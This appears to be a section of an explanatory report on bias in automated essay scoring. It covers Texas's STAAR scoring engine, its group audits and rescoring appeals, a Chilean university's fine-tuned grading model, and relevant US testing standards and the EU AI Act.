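Routing can widen gaps between groups even when it improves average accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In one, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Keeping only the half of its decisions it was most confident about raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent for the group of examples with the lowest accuracy, and from 77 to 95 percent for the next lowest. In another dataset, accuracy fell for the group where it was already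 lowest.

Routing low-confidence essays to human markers misses the errors a model makes with high confidence. If an engine has learned to associate short essays with low scores, it may give a brief, excellent essay a 3 with high confidence, and no person will see it. Jones and colleagues found that routing helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate for all of them. Having people mark a random sample of essays, as Texas also does, can reveal such errors but corrects only those in the sample.

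### Examples, rubrics and instructions

Users of a prompted model usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. In Gurin Schleifer and colleagues' biology study, GPT-4o disagreed with the expert on about 1.9 of the ten decisions per answer when the prompt included two scored examples, and about 1.4 when it included ten. Six examples did almost as well as ten. Marking was expensive because each answer required 30 requests. Running two newer models on 304 answers cost about $1,000, or more than $1.60 per answer for each model.

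Yang and colleagues suggest choosing examples by students from different backgrounds to reduce bias, but they didn't test this.

Giving a model the full rubric can raise or lower its agreement with raters. When Kucia and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B the complete rubric instead of a one-line instruction, agreement on overall essay scores rose from 0.533 to 0.601, and the model's average harshness almost disappeared. On English learners' essays, which were scored on six separate traits, the full rubric lowered agreement from 0.321 to 0.235 and made the marks harsher. The researchers suspect that a long list of criteria interferes with judging each trait.

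Telling a model to ignore style takes little effort, but Jadhav and colleagues found large penalties for casual wording even with that instruction. They think developers will probably need to retrain models on more varied writing.

### Correcting scores by group

If an audit finds that an engine under-scores a group by 0.1 points, adding 0.1 points to that group's marks would offset the gap, but United States law restricts such adjustments. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. That rule doesn't cover school exams, but a state that added points by race would be classifying students by race, which courts permit only for the most compelling reasons.

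The ethical objection to adjusting scores by group is that identical essays would get different marks depending on who wrote them. Some students would gain points even though the engine had never under-scored them, and every student would have to disclose their group. The adjustment might also be wrong, since rater noise can create an apparent gap between groups and two measures can differ on which group is disadvantaged.

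But leaving a known error in place is also unfair to the group. Developers can avoid part of the dilemma by using group data only to find the faulty feature, then changing its weight for everyone.

Even a legal and accurate group correction can miss individual-level bias. Suppose four students in a group all write essays that deserve a 4. Three write at length, and the engine gives each of them a 4.2. The fourth, Lena, makes the same points in half the words and gets a 3.4. The group's average error is

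(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.6) / 4 = 0

so the correction is zero, and Lena keeps losing 0.6 points on every essay.

A nonzero correction wouldn't solve the problem either. In a group with two writers like Lena and two wordier ones, the average error is −0.2, so the correction adds 0.2 to everyone's mark. The concise students now get 3.6 and the wordier ones 4.4. The group's average is right, but all four marks are wrong, and equally good writers are still 0.8 points apart.

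## How testing programs check and correct scores

A testing program can compare an engine's marks with human marks, have people read some responses, flag unusual ones, publish the results and accept appeals. These checks can reveal different kinds of bias.

| Check | Group-level bias | Individual-level bias |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing engine and human marks by group | Can catch it in the groups the program lists | Misses it |
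| Human reading of a random sample | Supplies the marks needed for the comparison | Could catch it if the program links several responses by one student |
| Flags for unusual responses | Misses it | Can catch badly misjudged responses, but not a habit |
| Published technical reports | Let outsiders look for it | Help only if they cover writing habits |
| Appeals | Miss it unless someone analyzes the results by group | Correct single marks that someone questions |

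Texas uses all five on its STAAR tests.

### Comparing marks by student group

Before launching its scoring engine, Texas had it rescore spring 2023 answers that people had already scored. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a fact sheet from a regional service center for schools, lists the groups in that comparison: male, female, Black, Hispanic or Latino, and White students. The list doesn't include economically disadvantaged students or English learners.

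The Texas Education Agency added both groups to its technical report on spring 2024, which compares the engine with human raters on a random tenth of responses. A negative SMD in this table means the engine gave lower scores than the human raters. The agency subtracts in the opposite order, so its published signs are reversed. The last column, calculated from the agency's counts, shows how many fewer essays than two-point reading answers each group has in the sample.

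| Group | SMD, ideas | SMD, conventions | SMD, third-grade conventions | Missing essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 7% |
| Male | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.11 | 12% |
| Black | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 13% |
| Latino | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 11% |
| White | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 6% |
| Economically disadvantaged | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 12% |
| English learner | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.08 | 14% |

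The first two columns average the results for eight essay questions, one per grade. On these averages, the engine scored every listed group almost exactly as human raters did. Differences were larger on single questions. In third-grade conventions, the engine under-scored White students by 0.15 standard deviations and English learners by 0.08. Texas allows a standardized mean difference of up to 0.15 for each group, instead of the usual 0.10, so even the result for White students passed.

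The comparison isn't limited to essays that received the same human score. If the engine tends to give scores closer to the middle, it would raise a weaker group's low scores, which could hide a penalty on that group's writing. The agency also doesn't report separate results for students with disabilities or for Asian students, the group for which other engines' scores have differed most from human raters' scores.

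The agency leaves automatic zeros out of its group results. These zeros must account for most of the missing essays, because the rules on very short essays and copied text gave zeros to nearly 9 percent of essays and don't apply to two-point reading answers. English learners apparently received these zeros more than twice as often as White students. Many of these essays may deserve a zero, but no person reads them, so readers can't tell from the published results whether the rules are fair.

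None of the listed groups is defined by how students write, but Texas already has the data to check whether its engine penalizes concise writers. It could compare the engine's scores on short and long essays that received the same human score in its random sample of about 288,000. It could also link students' essays across years. People read about 9 percent of essays, chosen at random, so roughly 3,000 of the 370,000 students in a typical grade would have a randomly read essay in two consecutive years. That is enough to test whether the engine's errors on a student's first essay predict its errors on the second. The state refits its engine each season, so this test would find only biases that persist from one version to the next.

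### Human readers and flags

Two people mark each essay that Texas sends for human scoring, and an expert steps in if they differ by more than a point on either part of the rubric. In the random sample, the engine's mark for ideas, on a scale from 0 to 6, differed from the human mark by at least two points for 7 to 13 percent of essays, depending on the grade level. The human mark counts for those essays, but errors of the same kind go uncorrected in the roughly 70 percent of essays that only the engine marks, unless someone appeals.

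On every question, expert raters gave zeros to at least 97 percent of the responses flagged for unfamiliar words. Most of these responses seem to be nonsense or non-attempts rather than writing in dialect or slang. The agency has suggested that it could stop sending them to people. Under its current rules, they would then automatically get zeros. In 2024, that would have included the flagged essays of roughly 50 third graders who earned credit for ideas.

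Another flag, which directly affects concise writers, sends an essay to an expert if the engine's two models disagree by more than a point, or if the essay is very short but earned more than the minimum mark. The second condition doesn't catch very short essays that the engine wrongly gave the minimum. Experts gave at least one point for ideas to 92 percent of the 5,025 third-grade essays that this flag caught. The agency doesn't report how many of those were short, so it isn't possible to tell from this figure how often brief essays deserved credit.

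### Who asks for a rescore

Of these checks, only appeals start with someone who knows the student. In Texas, only district staff can request a rescore, so a parent who doubts a mark has to go through the district. A rescore can't lower a mark, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

Districts filed 2,758 requests about reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, Menchaca reported. More than 13,300 scores went up in 2026. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, says the number of requests grew because superintendents and the press spread word of the process.

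Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of the Texas Tribune's reporting, says that more than 250 districts and charter networks filed rescoring requests in 2026, including Dallas, Katy, Northside and Cypress-Fairbanks. Nearly 90 percent of them had at least one score raised. A district pays $50 for each test whose score doesn't change. At the statewide success rate of about 21 percent, districts pay nearly $200 in fees for every score raised.

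Texas districts have a strong reason to pay for rescoring. Test results affect the A-to-F ratings that the state gives schools, and years of low ratings can lead it to replace a district's elected board. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests, and 34 percent received higher scores. The district estimates that requested and automatic rescores together improved the ratings of five schools. Arlington's district spent more than $170,000 to have 4,300 tests scored by hand, CBS News reported. Six of its schools rose by a letter grade, although the district's overall rating rose only from 76 to 77. The North East district filed no requests because it reviewed its students' scores and decided that rescoring wouldn't help them or its ratings.

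This incentive directs rescoring toward students near a boundary between performance levels. A student in the middle of a level, or in a district that doesn't file appeals, may keep an equally wrong score. If the districts that file serve different kinds of students from those that don't, appeals could create a gap between groups even when the scoring engine creates none. The rescoring figures in the Tribune's reporting aren't broken down by student group, so they can't show whether this has happened.

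Texas now depends less on districts to get essays rescored. Since December 2025, it has automatically rescored essays for free when a student is within one point of the next performance level, according to a notice from the Texas Education Agency (2026). This should help borderline students in every district, but it doesn't cover concise writers who lose points and score further below the next level.

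### Why 58 percent is not an error rate

Of the reading scores that Texas raised in 2026, 58 percent had first come from the engine and 42 percent from people. These shares alone don't show whether the engine makes more mistakes than people, because the published figures don't include how many of the 64,489 requests concerned each kind of score. The table shows what three possible splits of the requests would imply.

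| Requests about engine scores | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The last row assumes that the engine's share of requests matched its share of all scores in spring 2024. In that case, human scores would have gone up nearly twice as often as the engine's. That still wouldn't prove the engine more accurate, because Texas sends many of the hardest responses to human scorers.

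Districts request rescoring for tests whose scores look too low or lie close to a boundary, so the share of scores raised is weak evidence of how accurately the millions of other tests were scored.

Ordinary disagreement between raters could produce many of the increases. In spring 2024, two human raters gave the same essay the same mark for ideas only 60 to 69 percent of the time. If half of their disagreements go each way, a new rater would give a higher mark to about 16 to 20 percent of essays. Texas counts only the increases. The comparison is rough because each test has three written answers and the agency may rescore them differently, but it shows that a success rate of 21 percent can arise without consistent under-scoring.

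The Texas Observer reported that before Texas adopted its automated scoring engine, the Lewisville school district paid ETS, then the state's contractor, to review suspicious scores, and 20 percent of those scores rose.

The random sample is much better evidence of the engine's overall accuracy than essays chosen because their scores looked wrong. In spring 2024, the engine's average ideas mark was slightly higher than the human average in seven of eight grades. Its average conventions mark was higher in four grades and lower in four. These averages show no sign of general under-scoring, but about a sixth of the sampled essays had also been used to refit or test the engine, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. The 2026 engine could also behave differently.

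### The agency's defense

Part of the agency's case for the engine is that hand-scoring everything would cost millions more each year and delay results. Its spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, told Menchaca that "human experts drive the scoring", since people set the standard that the engine imitates and mark the responses it has trouble scoring. Officials also point out that fewer than 0.5 percent of written reading answers had their scores changed after rescoring. That figure is low mostly because few answers were rescored, and neither it nor the 58 percent is an error rate.

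The agency has a stronger answer to complaints about zeros. After the engine was introduced, superintendents reported a surge of zeros on written answers. The agency blamed a new rubric, according to NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system*, and said that many students in the first round, in December 2023, were retaking the exam. Its data from the following spring support the rubric explanation. In every grade, people gave more zeros for ideas than the engine did on essays that both had marked. In fifth grade, people gave zeros to 47 percent of essays and the engine to 38 percent. The comparison excludes the automatic zeros and doesn't cover the December exam.

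Scores that are accurate on average may not be enough to restore confidence. A group of districts sued over the state's use of computer scoring, arguing that it had compromised the test's validity. Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, sees the rise in requests as a sign that teachers who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores, whether a person or a machine assigned them.

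### A classroom engine without these checks

An instructor can use a scoring engine with far fewer checks than a testing program applies. In *Algorithmic Fairness Audit of an AI Tool for Student Assessment*, Carú and Calderón (2026) examined an engine used in an engineering course at a Chilean university. They had fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, on 1,240 assignments that instructors had graded. The engine ran on a local computer and, without human intervention, gave 55 students written comments and marks from 1 to 7.

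Two instructors had validated the engine on 124 other assignments. Its marks correlated with theirs at 0.86 and differed by an average of 0.42 points. The study does not report these results separately by student group.

In the course itself, women averaged 5.82 and men 6.61. Carú and Calderón interpret this and other differences as signs that the engine reproduced the course's preference for a formal, technical style. The evidence is too weak to establish that, because no person marked the 55 students' assignments for comparison. The gap might reflect the quality of the work, bias or both. It was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p rose from 0.032 to 0.096).

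The published statistics are also inconsistent. The averages and standard deviations imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, but the study reports 0.48. Even with correct statistics, a class of 23 women and 32 men would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if the gap were about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, several times the size of most group differences in the large audits. The other comparisons examined the engine's comments, not its marks, and one included only six Indigenous students.

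The study also offers weak evidence that an engine could favor brevity. Of the high-scoring assignments in the training data, 78 percent used what Carú and Calderón call a technical-concise style. Without the figure for low-scoring assignments, we can't tell whether concise writing earned better marks. Still, an engine trained on engineering coursework might learn a different preference from one trained on timed school essays.

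Forty-two students answered a survey about the scoring engine, and 76 percent of the responses were requests to see its criteria or to be able to appeal to an instructor. Carú and Calderón recommend that instructors review borderline marks and any result that affects a student's progress. In a class of 55, this review may be the most useful check, because an instructor can correct a misjudged assignment without first proving a pattern of errors.

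### Professional standards and law

The main professional rules in the United States are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. They call on testing programs to document the accuracy of computer scoring and the basis for the method, monitor scoring quality, and correct systematic errors. For written responses, they call for evidence that scores are valid for relevant groups of test-takers.

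The *Standards* set no numerical limit on bias. They are not law, but they have some legal weight because federal law requires states' school tests to be consistent with nationally recognized testing standards. That requirement doesn't apply to an instructor who uses a chat model to mark coursework.

The European Union's AI Act generally treats AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, whether a national exam board or a single university uses them. Developers of such systems must manage risks, examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias. Schools and other users must tell students that the system is in use and assign competent people to oversee it. A school that adapts a general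 chat model for marking could take on the developer's duties too.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act's bias rules fit group-level bias better than a penalty on concise writers, because discrimination law doesn't normally protect concise writers as a group. The Act's accuracy and oversight rules apply no matter who is affected. If a decision based on the engine's mark has serious consequences, such as failing a course, the student may also have a right to an explanation of the engine's role. That explanation could show that the engine relies heavily on length, but the Act doesn't guarantee the student a new mark.
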